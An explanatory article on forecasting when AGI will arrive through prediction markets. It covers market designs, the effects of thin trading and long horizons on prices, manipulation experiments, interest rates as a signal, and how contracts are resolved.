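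Manifold's largest question about AGI dates, *AGI When?*, has a range for each year, but its headline number is the average, which people easily misread. According to its description, the question is meant to find the community's median. One user noticed that the headline was 2031 while the ranges up to 2029 already held 62% of the probability, and another had to explain that the site was showing a weighted average. The average was 2032 in December 2025, 2038 by March 2026, and 2046 in May.

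The last range, labelled 2049, also covers all later years. One trader who didn't know this had bet heavily on AGI coming after 2025, and worried about losing everything if it came in 2051.

An expected year of 2046 could mean that traders are confident of the mid-2040s, or that they give 2028 a 14% chance and put the other 86% on the last date range. The question requires AI to pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and some traders doubt that anyone will ever organise such a test. So even if the expected year jumps by 14 years in five months, that needn't mean that anyone expects capable AI to arrive later.

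### One market maker for every interval

Fixed ranges also fit some beliefs badly. An expert may think AGI will come within three years of a particular data centre opening in mid-2028, and no set of calendar years matches that period. *Betting on the Real Line*, by Gao, Chen and Pennock, describes a market in which traders choose both ends of the interval, and the contract pays $1 if the outcome falls inside it.

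Without a market maker, an auctioneer has to find sets of orders that carry no risk. Suppose one person offers 35 cents for "before 2032", another 40 cents for "2032 to 2044", and a third 30 cents for "2045 or later, or never". The auctioneer collects $1.05 and owes exactly $1 whatever happens, so it can accept all three. But if the third person wants "2040 or later, or never", the auctioneer would owe $2 if AGI arrived between 2040 and 2044, and has to turn the set down. Gao and colleagues show that a computer can find the best match quickly. They worry more that giving a small group more intervals to choose from makes a match less likely.

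Hanson's automated market maker lets people trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. It keeps one price for each year, and the price of any interval is the sum of the prices of the years in it. When somebody buys "2028 to 2032", the prices of those years rise, the prices of all other years fall, and every deadline price is recalculated from them. The prices therefore can't contradict each other, and every trade updates the same probability distribution.

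The drawback is that the operator, who subsidizes the market, faces a loss with no upper limit if traders can choose intervals as short as they like, because the greatest possible loss grows with the number of separate outcomes. Gao and colleagues prove that requiring a minimum interval length doesn't solve this. They also tried a market in which the winners share the pool. That limits the operator's loss, but a trader can then pick the right interval and still lose money.

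For AI timelines, the unlimited loss matters less than it seems. With b = 100 and equal opening prices, the operator could lose at most $433 on a market with one outcome for each year from 2026 to 2100, plus one for "later or never". Dividing the same period into days raises the maximum loss to $1,022, and dividing it into minutes raises it to $1,749, though nobody can usefully forecast the arrival of AGI to the minute. The maximum loss on a yes-or-no market with the same b is $69, so covering the whole distribution by year could cost the operator about six times as much as covering a single point on it.

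*Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents two improved designs. One gives the same prices as Hanson's market maker but stores them in a branching structure, so trades stay quick to process even with very many intervals. The other runs several markets side by side, some with coarse ranges and others with fine ones.

Suppose "before 2040" costs 50 cents in the coarse market, and a purchase in the fine market pushes the combined price of "before 2033" and "2033 to 2039" up to 60 cents. The program buys the coarse contract and sells the two fine ones until the prices agree, then gives the profit to the trader whose purchase caused the mismatch. Because the program does the arbitrage, the correction doesn't depend on a 2% return attracting traders.

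The operator of this design can also put most of the subsidy into the coarse ranges. If the subsidy shrinks fast enough as the ranges get finer, the operator's total loss stays below a fixed amount, however precisely people bet. This would suit forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since experts may well know something about which decade is more likely but little about whether June is more likely than July. In simulations, prices settled quickly in both the coarse and the fine markets, whichever kind of information the traders had. But the traders were programs, so the simulations don't show whether people would use the market well.

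The closest thing to a test with people is the Gates Hillman market at Carnegie Mellon University, which forecast the opening day of a new computer science building. Dudík and colleagues describe a market with 365 outcomes, one for each day of a year, in which traders bet by choosing a start date and an end date. Othman and Sandholm, who ran it, report that prices anticipated official news about the opening as well as reacting to it. So people can trade a full distribution over dates, and the prices can contain information. However, the building had a schedule, and some people on campus probably knew how far behind it was.

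### Trading whole curves

*Distribution Markets* (2024), written by Dave White for the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, describes the market design that comes closest to having traders draw a distribution, as experts do. The market has a current curve, and a trader proposes a new one. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the height of the new curve at that outcome minus the height of the old one.

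Suppose the market's curve is bell-shaped and centred on the start of 2035, with a standard deviation of five years and a peak of $100. A trader moves the centre to the start of 2032.

| AGI arrives at the start of | Old curve | New curve | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $38 | $73 | +$35 |
| 2032 | $84 | $100 | +$16 |
| 2035 | $100 | $84 | −$16 |
| 2038 | $84 | $49 | −$35 |
| 2050 | $1 | $0 | −$1 |

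The trader has to deposit the largest possible loss, which here is about $35 and occurs if arrival is in mid-2038. They don't have to choose among 20 contracts or work out which pair makes the right bet.

To stop people from simply drawing a taller curve everywhere, the market fixes the total of the squared heights:

∫ f(x)² dx = k²,

where f(x) is the height at date x and k is a constant. Under this rule, traders maximise their expected profit by proposing a curve in proportion to their own probability distribution, so the market rewards honesty in the way a proper scoring rule does.

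A narrower bell curve has a higher peak, and the market maker can never owe more than the money behind it, so it has to reject curves that are too narrow. With $200 behind the example above, it would reject any curve with a standard deviation below 1.25 years. White sees this limit as useful protection against people with inside information. The limit would be a nuisance for forecasting the release date of GPT-5, his own example, but hardly anyone is certain enough about the date of AGI to be affected.

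The possibility that AGI never arrives is a bigger difficulty. A bell curve over dates can't assign it any probability, and the market would have no date at which to settle. The operator could run one yes-or-no contract on whether AGI arrives before 2100 and a separate curve market that refunds everyone if it doesn't. Bell curves also can't express a view like Tom's, which peaks in the next year or two and puts most of the remaining probability far away. White's method allows any shape in principle, but he worked out the details mainly for bell curves because they make the required deposit much easier for the software to find.

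### The formats on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Manifold has the widest choice, because its users write the questions. Besides separate deadline contracts and *AGI When?*, they have set up single questions with an independent yes-or-no answer for each year, such as Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, and questions where only one year can win, such as Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*

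A series of separate contracts depends on its creator more than it seems to. The creator of the series used above deleted their account in early 2025. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, someone then asked traders whether all the contracts should follow the result of *AGI When?* instead. That would have kept the series consistent but changed what people had bet on.

Kalshi uses series of contracts with successive deadlines, which the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare resells. As of April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The remaining 56% isn't assigned to any date, so the series has no median. For an announcement by any company, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

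Polymarket has offered a yes-or-no contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI within a given year, but such a contract gives only one point on a probability distribution over dates. Polymarket's software already supports date ranges. Its market on Anthropic's valuation uses them and sensibly includes a last option for the event not happening.

### When one contract is enough

Yes-or-no contracts are popular because newcomers can understand them easily and all the trading on a question goes into one price. This makes the price harder to move. If a foundation spent a $7,000 subsidy on a full distribution instead of a single contract, a trader would need only a sixth as much money to move the forecast.

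Contracts on whether AGI will arrive before a given date are easier to settle than contracts on the exact year. Suppose AI becomes generally capable so gradually that reasonable people date AGI anywhere from 2029 to 2032. A contract on "before 2028" still clearly resolves No, and one on "before 2035" clearly resolves Yes. In a market with one range per year, the payouts depend on which of the four years the judge picks.

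Sometimes the reader needs only one point on the distribution. A ministry may have to decide this year whether to fund a safety institute that can't open before 2030. If the institute would be worthless once AGI had arrived, the decision depends on the probability of AGI before 2030, and the difference between Ana and Tom over the 2040s is irrelevant. A good price for that one deadline would help the ministry more than a full distribution built from contracts that few people trade.

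## Why do long-dated AI markets attract little money, and what does that do to their prices?

Someone who buys a contract on AGI by 2040 may have to leave their money in it for well over a decade. Few people want to do that, and the few who do can set a price far from the probability most people would give.

### How much people trade

Kalshi's series on when OpenAI will announce AGI had attracted $809,530 of trading by June 2026, according to Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*. Polymarket's contract on an announcement by the end of 2026 had attracted only $78,000, from 504 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades. Sports and elections attract far more money. Fortune put Kalshi and Polymarket bets on the World Cup final at $5.7 billion, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) gives figures for the 2024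 US presidential election.

| Market | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| World Cup final, July 2026 (Kalshi and Polymarket) | $5.7 billion |
| Winner of the 2024 presidential election (Polymarket) | about $3.6 billion |
| Winner of the 2024 presidential election (Kalshi) | over $250 million |
| Release of a new OpenAI model | nearly $10 million |
| Cost of renting AI chips, to 27 July 2026 (Kalshi) | $4.4 million |
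| Whether Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 (Polymarket) | $1.8 million |
| When OpenAI will announce AGI, all deadlines (Kalshi) | $0.8 million |
| Whether OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | $0.08 million |

These totals cover different lengths of time and count a dollar again whenever it changes hands, so small differences between them mean little. But the World Cup total is about 7,000 times the total for Kalshi's OpenAI series, a gap too large for either problem to explain.

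People do like betting on AI. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports $10 million in trading on a model release. That is 12 times the trading on Kalshi's whole OpenAI series. Even a market on the rental price of AI chips drew more than that series, according to Fortune (2026). The popular contracts probably attract more money largely because most pay out within days or weeks, though it also helps that everyone can agree on whether a company has released a model.

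For a trader who wants to correct a price, how much they can buy now matters more than past trading. Struct lists $9,139 of liquidity for Polymarket's contract, which is roughly the value of the offers waiting in its order book. One trader with a few thousand dollars could probably move the price a long way. Interest may also be fading, since Struct shows $358,000 and 1,000 traders for the earlier version of this contract, which had a December 2025 deadline.

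None of these contracts has a distant deadline. Kalshi's AGI series stop at around 2031, so anyone who wants to bet on the 2040s has to use Manifold's play money or arrange a private bet. Asterisk estimates that sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. A company that earns fees from trading presumably has little reason to list a contract that people would buy once and hold until 2045.

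### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years. It settles at the end of the ten years and pays no interest, while a savings account pays 4% a year. Everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive in that time.

At 4% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 1 / 1.04¹⁰, or 67.6 cents, today. If a Yes contract has a 50% chance of paying that dollar, it is worth 33.8 cents, and nobody will pay more. A No contract is also worth 33.8 cents, so nobody will buy one until the price of Yes reaches 66.2 cents. At any Yes price between 34 and 66 cents, people do better by leaving their money in the bank. The price can therefore stay anywhere in that range, perhaps at the level set by the last careless trade.

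More generally, let q be the probability that everyone believes, r the interest rate and T the number of years, and write d for 1 / (1 + r)ᵀ. The price can be anywhere from

qd to 1 − (1 − q)d.

The width of this range is 1 − d, whatever people believe.

If every trader is certain that AGI won't arrive within ten years, a No contract is sure to pay $1 at the end of that period. That dollar is worth only 67.6 cents today, so nobody buys No while Yes costs less than 32.4 cents. A newspaper could therefore read the Yes price as a 32% chance of AGI, even though no trader expects it to arrive in that time.

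| Years until the contract settles | Possible prices if everyone believes 50% | Highest price if everyone believes 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% to 52% | 4% |
| 2 | 46% to 54% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% to 59% | 18% |
| 10 | 34% to 66% | 32% |
| 25 | 19% to 81% | 62% |

The long wait for a payout tends to push prices towards 50%, because most of the range of possible prices lies above traders' actual estimate for unlikely events and below it for likely ones. For example, if everyone gives AGI a 5% chance within ten years, the price can be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

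Unlikely events stay overpriced longer than they stay underpriced, which the economist Werner Antweiler explained in 2012 by comparing what each side has to pay. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 20% chance, and a winning bet pays $1. If the price is two cents too low, a Yes buyer pays 18 cents and expects to make 11%. If it is two cents too high, a No buyer pays 78 cents and expects to make less than 3%, which may not be worth the wait.

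In real markets people disagree, which allows some trading. If the ten-year contract costs 50 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely values the contract at 54 cents and will buy. But anyone who puts the probability between 26% and 74% won't trade, and that probably includes many of the people whose views a government would most like to know.

Traders can also sell before the contract settles. This helps if the price soon moves in their favor, but the next buyer will pay less because they face the rest of the wait. In the market where everyone believes the probability is zero, the price of Yes could drift down from 32 cents to nothing over the ten years. Someone who bought No at the start would earn 4% a year, the same as in the bank, but with the added risk that the exchange goes out of business.

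The range is narrower if the contract pays Yes holders as soon as AGI arrives. Suppose traders still put the probability at 50% and think AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years. Yes holders who win will wait five years on average, so their contract is worth 41 cents today. The upper limit stays at 66 cents because No holders still have to wait until the deadline. With early payment, the price can therefore be too high by more than it can be too low, and the 32-cent price in the market where everyone puts the probability at zero doesn't change.

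### Interest on stakes

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on staked money. Kalshi started doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives their rates as 3.25% and 4%, close to the yield on US government debt at the time.

Kalshi's interest on stakes removes most of the problem for anyone whose alternative is a savings account. If stakes earn 3.25% and savings earn 4%, the ten-year range shrinks from 34–66 cents to about 45–55, and the highest price a contract can hold when everyone gives the event zero probability falls from 32 cents to 9. These figures assume that the contract's price stays level and that Kalshi keeps paying 3.25% for a decade, which it hasn't promised. For a contract with three and a half years to run, like Kalshi's "before 2030" deadline in June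 2026, the range is only about three cents wide, compared with 13 without interest.

But many traders would otherwise buy shares, which have returned about 10% a year over the long run. Shares are risky, but so is a bet on AGI. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. Maresca gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each, after which the price falls to 25 cents. The trader now earns interest on $250, although she put in $500.

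No long-dated market has yet run from start to finish while paying interest, so Maresca simulated some. The traders were ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told half to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one, and gave each $10,000. Each also saw 200 random draws that gave evidence about an event's true probability, which was always 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds, then put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year, a risky one with an expected return of 10%, or a mix of the two.

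The event was four days away in half of the 400 simulated markets and two years away in the other half. Half of the markets in each group paid interest on positions.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
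| Trading per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

Without interest, the longer wait cut the traders' holdings by more than three quarters but added only 0.7 points to the average error. Antweiler's model, which Maresca adapted to the same conditions, predicted an error of about six points. Interest removed 83% of the extra error and brought back most of the money. Its effect on the gap between offers was small, and in the final round it was not statistically significant.

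The result for holdings is believable because it follows from simple arithmetic about returns. The small pricing error is harder to apply to AGI. The simulated traders nearly agreed because they all had good evidence about the true probability, but nobody has 200 draws from the distribution of AGI dates. Maresca had also dropped the most cautious traders after they rarely bought contracts in a pilot, so real participation is probably lower than in the simulation. Two years is also a short horizon for forecasting AGI.

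Data from real traders suggest a larger problem. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Maresca reports that they found prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points when the event was more than 100 days away. He suggests that much of this error reflects real uncertainty about distant events, but uncertainty alone shouldn't bias a price. If traders know little about a set of events and price them all at 20 cents, about 20% of them should still happen.

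Manifold has tried loans instead. It lends traders some of the mana they have staked so they can use it in other markets while they wait. This is easy for Manifold because it issues its own currency, but a real-money exchange would have to find the cash and then recover it from traders who had lost their bets.

### When winning money is worth less

Interest compensates people for waiting, but it doesn't help those who expect money to matter less after AGI, just as forecasting scores would. The 2020 LessWrong thread has a good example.

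Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were among the shortest in the thread, gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving before 2030. Another user, SDM, gave it 5%. One of the organisers proposed a bet at the average of the two, 22%. SDM would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. Each would gain $17 on average by their own probabilities, which is 0.39 × 78 − 0.61 × 22 for Kokotajlo and 0.95 × 22 − 0.05 × 78 for SDM.

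Kokotajlo replied that if he won, he would either not be around to collect or need money much less. As he saw it, he had a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing of value, an expected loss of about $13. SDM was happy to accept, and joked that if he lost he would have bigger things to worry about. The same consideration makes the bet more attractive to the person betting against AGI, because paying out $78 hurts less if money matters less after AGI.

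Two months later, when Amandango's *Betting Thread* (2020) invited LessWrong users to bet on each other's forecasts, Kokotajlo offered his timelines but asked people to keep the bets small for this reason. He also worried that betting would make it harder for him, and for anyone who bet on longer timelines, to change their minds.

The effect on a market price can be large. Let q be a trader's probability of AGI, p the price of a Yes contract, and w the value of a dollar after AGI compared with a dollar without it. The buyer gains 1 − p dollars if AGI arrives and loses p dollars if it doesn't, so they break even when

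q × w × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p, which gives p = qw / (qw + 1 − q).

If money is worth a tenth as much after AGI, Kokotajlo's 39% supports a price of 0.039 / 0.649, or only 6%.

| Value of a dollar after AGI | Most that Kokotajlo (39%) would pay | Most that SDM (5%) would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 56¢ | 10¢ |
| The same | 39¢ | 5¢ |
| Half as much | 24¢ | 3¢ |
| A tenth as much | 6¢ | 0.5¢ |
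| Nothing | 0¢ | 0¢ |

So a price of 6 cents could come from traders who think AGI is unlikely, or from traders who think it has a 39% chance of arriving and making their winnings nearly useless. Having to wait for a payout can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high, while the prospect of useless winnings lowers it, and nobody has a good way to measure either effect in a real AGI market.

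The size of the effect depends on the contract. If OpenAI announced AGI tomorrow, a dollar would buy about the same groceries the next day, and traders could spend their winnings long before the economy changed, so the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts are not much affected. A contract on AI that can do every job would be affected far more, and one on human extinction could never pay anyone who bet that it would happen.

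### Loans, and traders who still want money

One solution is to give the bettor who expects AGI the money up front. Kokotajlo had already done this for another bet on timelines, in which a third person, Jonas Vollmer, agreed to lend him his possible winnings. If Kokotajlo lost, he would repay the loan with interest in 2030, and if he won, his opponent would repay it. Kokotajlo thought this was better than nothing but not very attractive, because it amounted to a loan at a higher interest rate than he could get elsewhere. He would be excused from repaying only if AGI arrived, when he expected not to care about the debt.

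The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, made a simpler bet of this kind in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This works because Caplan trusts Yudkowsky to pay. An exchange that paid thousands of strangers in advance would have to chase many of them for repayment a decade later.

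The market might not need any of this if enough other traders expect money to keep its value. Some may expect it to be worth more. A person who thinks AI will take their job and make investors rich could value a dollar after AGI at two dollars today. If they put the probability of AGI at 39%, they would pay up to 56 cents for the contract. If these traders have enough money, their buying can push the price close to their probability or above it.

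There may not be enough traders who expect AGI soon and also expect money to keep its value afterwards. The people who expect AGI soonest seem more likely than most to think it will change everything, while those who expect money to keep its value often think AGI is far away. If so, the second group will set the price of a contract on early AGI, and the first group will think it too low. Supporters of play-money markets say that many traders mostly want to correct the forecast or show that they were right. Traders can have that motive even if they expect money to become worthless, but it is stronger for stakes of $20 than for the sums needed to move a large market.

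### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 using interest rates instead. Someone who expects AGI to make them much richer has less reason to save now, and someone who expects it to kill them has none. Both would want to borrow more and lend less, so real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should rise. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that investors didn't expect AI to do either in the next 30 years.

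A 39% chance of AGI within ten years is about a 5% chance each year. If every lender shared Kokotajlo's belief and thought repayment would be worthless after AGI, those who would otherwise lend for ten years at 4% a year would want about 9%.

This approach is attractive mainly because the bond market is vast and an investor who thinks its prices are wrong can profit before AGI arrives. They can bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. If in 2029 other investors come to expect AGI, the bet pays off then, while money is still useful. The bet also doesn't require a definition of AGI, because it is on interest rates.

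Critics have made several good objections. The first is that most investors may never have thought seriously about AGI, in which case low rates show only that they are ignoring it. An investor who has thought about it can't easily correct the rates, because betting against bonds costs money every year until other people change their minds. Traders in the much smaller prediction markets face the same cost of waiting.

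The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, particularly if they think owning capital will be the only way to have an income afterwards. That would push interest rates down. A 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen.

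Interest rates are reasonable evidence that investors as a whole aren't confident of a transformed economy within a few years. But rates also respond to government borrowing, inflation and the age of the population, so nobody can use them to tell a median AGI date of 2040 from one of 2060. They also provide almost no evidence about milder forms of AGI.

### How long a mistaken price lasts

If few people trade, a price that someone has pushed too high or too low may stay there. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 Manifold markets on politics, war, AI and other subjects. In each market, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone, and then watched what other traders did.

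The random changes initially raised prices in the first group by about ten points relative to the second. The effect was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of it in two months. Moving each market cost at most 200 mana, about $2 at the time, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more.

They think the changes lasted partly because traders learn from the price. Someone who sees 55% may assume that others have a reason for it and raise their own estimate a little. In their simulations, traders who relied completely on the price never corrected it. A five-point change is also small enough to look plausible, while a jump from 20% to 80% would probably attract more suspicion.

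Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Within a week, traders reversed 33% of the price change in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. They reversed 47% where Metaculus had the same question, presumably because they could check the price against another forecast, and 23% where it didn't. Both differences fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The Metaculus result is mildly encouraging for AGI markets, since traders can compare their prices with plenty of published AGI forecasts.

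Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money, in markets that Manifold briefly ran with a currency traders could exchange for dollars. They moved 110 prices by four points each, at an average cost of $15.72, and got broadly similar results.

The experiment excluded markets that would settle after 2025, which the researchers thought might be easier to manipulate. AGI markets probably are, because a trader who corrects a false price may wait years to be paid. A company raising money or a campaigner wanting headlines might have reason to manipulate an AGI contract, and could do it for less than the cost of an advertisement.

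In a large market, the same behaviour costs far more and moves the price less. Before the 2024 election, one trader reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's in the last month of the campaign, and they don't claim that this trader caused the difference.

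### Are thinly traded prices less accurate?

That election also lets us compare busy and quiet markets on the same exchange. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, which based its probabilities largely on polls. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over days. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

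| Contests on Kalshi | Amount traded | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

(The first row includes a second contract on the national race, and all the amounts count only purchases.)

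Kalshi did better where people had traded millions of dollars than where they had traded thousands. Its district prices were barely more accurate than a coin toss, and they beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's district forecasts at Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees. In a busy market, traders would have corrected the prices by taking that profit. But each district had attracted only about $10,000 of trading, so there was little money to be made.

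Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from one week's bad luck. Kalshi opened the district contracts only six days before the election, and the district results aren't independent, because a national swing affects all of them. FiveThirtyEight also did badly in the presidential race, where it underestimated Trump's chances, so luck affected its results as well as Kalshi's. The result is suggestive and fits what one would expect from the incentives, but it isn't persuasive by itself.

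In Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, which covers many more subjects, markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days. In shorter markets, the amount of trading made no statistically significant difference. This is a correlation, and busy markets may simply be about events that people know more about. But all the AGI contracts are in the longer group, where trading seems to matter, and they have very little of it.

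Asterisk also describes how markets on serious questions can miss badly when few people trade. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged about $8,000 of trading each. One asked whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price was 3 cents, implying a 3% chance, but cases did exceed 35,000. One miss proves little, since 3% events do sometimes happen, but Asterisk reports several big misses in the series. Those traders learned within weeks that they were wrong, whereas people betting on whether AGI will arrive in the 2040s will have to wait much longer to find out.

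## What counts as the event, who decides, and why do published dates differ so much?

Every prediction market contract on AGI eventually requires someone to rule on whether AGI has arrived. Survey organisers never have to make that ruling, because no money depends on it. As a result, market and survey questions are mostly about different events, but people quote the answers side by side as if they were forecasts of the same thing.

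### What each question requires

Metaculus has two AGI questions. It now calls the event in the easier one "weakly general" AI, though the original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called it simply AGI. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test at the level of a chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that a reader needs common sense to interpret
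- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain an exam answer or describe what it sees in the game, so a developer can't just bundle four specialised programs.

For the harder question, Metaculus requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. The AI must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%. It must also solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems called APPS at the first attempt. Finally, it must have the robotic ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model car, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, which lists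 both sets of tests. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would therefore fail.

The other main questions use quite different events:

| Question | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier | One system passes four tests | The question's author and two AI experts he chooses, if people disagree |
| Metaculus, harder | One system passes four harder tests | Metaculus |
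| Manifold's deadline series | AI can do any intellectual task a human can | The question's creator, who has since left the site |
| Manifold's *AGI When?* | AI passes a high-quality Turing test | The question's creator |
| Kalshi's AGI series | OpenAI (or, in a second series, any company) announces AGI | Kalshi, based on company statements |
| Polymarket's 2026 contract | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of the year | Holders of a cryptocurrency, if people disagree |
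| LEAP | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | The panel |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Nobody |

Even the detailed criteria leave gaps. Metaculus' easier question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Developers train current models on much of the public internet, which probably contains far more than ten, so a strict judge could reject a system that does the mathematics easily. In *AGI When?*, Manifold does not settle the format of the test. It refers traders to either a Metaculus question or a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

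LEAP's organisers avoid having to judge whether AGI exists by asking whether most of the panel will agree that it does, which they can check with a poll. The drawback is that panelists have to forecast other people's opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks experts will argue for five years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050.

### Why a market needs a judge

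A trader who loses money on a vague contract has a strong incentive to dispute the result. The contract's price therefore depends on how traders expect the judge to rule, as well as on how they expect AI to progress.

Let a be the probability that AGI arrives by the deadline. Let h be the probability that the judge rules Yes if it has arrived, and f the probability that the judge rules Yes if it hasn't. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth

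a × h + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance. They think the judge would recognise it 90% of the time if it arrived, and would mistake something impressive for it 20% of the time if it didn't. A contract that pays $1 if the judge declares AGI is then worth 0.27 + 0.14, or 41 cents. The extra 11 cents come from the judge's expected errors, not from the trader's view of when AGI will arrive.

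Question writers can reduce this problem by choosing something a judge can look up, such as an exam score or a press release. Traders then know how the judge will rule, but the formula still applies because the substitute and AGI may not coincide. For example, a company can announce AGI without having it, or have it without announcing it.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, guessed in 2024 that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds on Manifold had an ambiguity big enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%. He thought fewer than 5% of markets on Polymarket were contentious. Question writers often don't specify whether an AI taking a benchmark may search the web, or whether it may try a problem many times and submit its most common answer. Two of Pfau's three largest Manifold positions depended heavily on details that the question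 writer had left out.

These are one user's impressions, and the Polymarket figure covers all subjects, most of which are easier to define than AI. But the ordering is unsurprising, since anyone can write a question on Manifold, while Polymarket's staff choose the questions there. Pfau thought it would be easy to halve the share of ambiguous AI questions but hard to reduce it to 5%.

### Betting on an announcement

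The odds that AGI will be announced can differ widely from the odds that it will arrive, which is the event people care about. In early 2025, Kalshi gave a 24% chance and Polymarket a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, while Manifold gave a 14% chance that AGI would actually arrive.

If AGI had to exist before anyone could announce it, the first two numbers couldn't be higher than the third. Suppose Kalshi's traders agreed with Manifold's 14% and were sure that OpenAI would announce AGI if it existed. The formula then gives f, the chance that OpenAI would claim AGI in a year without it, as (24 − 14) / 86, or about 12%. If they thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would be the one to announce it, f would be about 20%. These estimates are rough, because the sites have different traders and Kalshi's may simply have been more optimistic about AI.

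OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025, so No was the correct result for both contracts. Anyone who bought No on Kalshi at 76 cents would have made 24 cents before fees. Metaculus also resolved No on a narrower question, whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still described the company as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

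Current contracts differ in how much they leave to the judge. Solflare lists a one-sentence rule for Kalshi's series on OpenAI. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, and OpenAI itself is the source. For Kalshi's series on any company, Solflare lists a more specific rule, which requires the company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI and excludes phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI".

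Polymarket's 2026 contract stood at 12% in early June. ClearMarket's page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the contract's rules as relying on several sources, with no tie-break if the sources conflict. An approved user proposes a result, which stands unless somebody challenges it. If the challenge persists, people who hold a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, so traders also have to predict how those holders would vote.

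### "Welcome to the AGI era"

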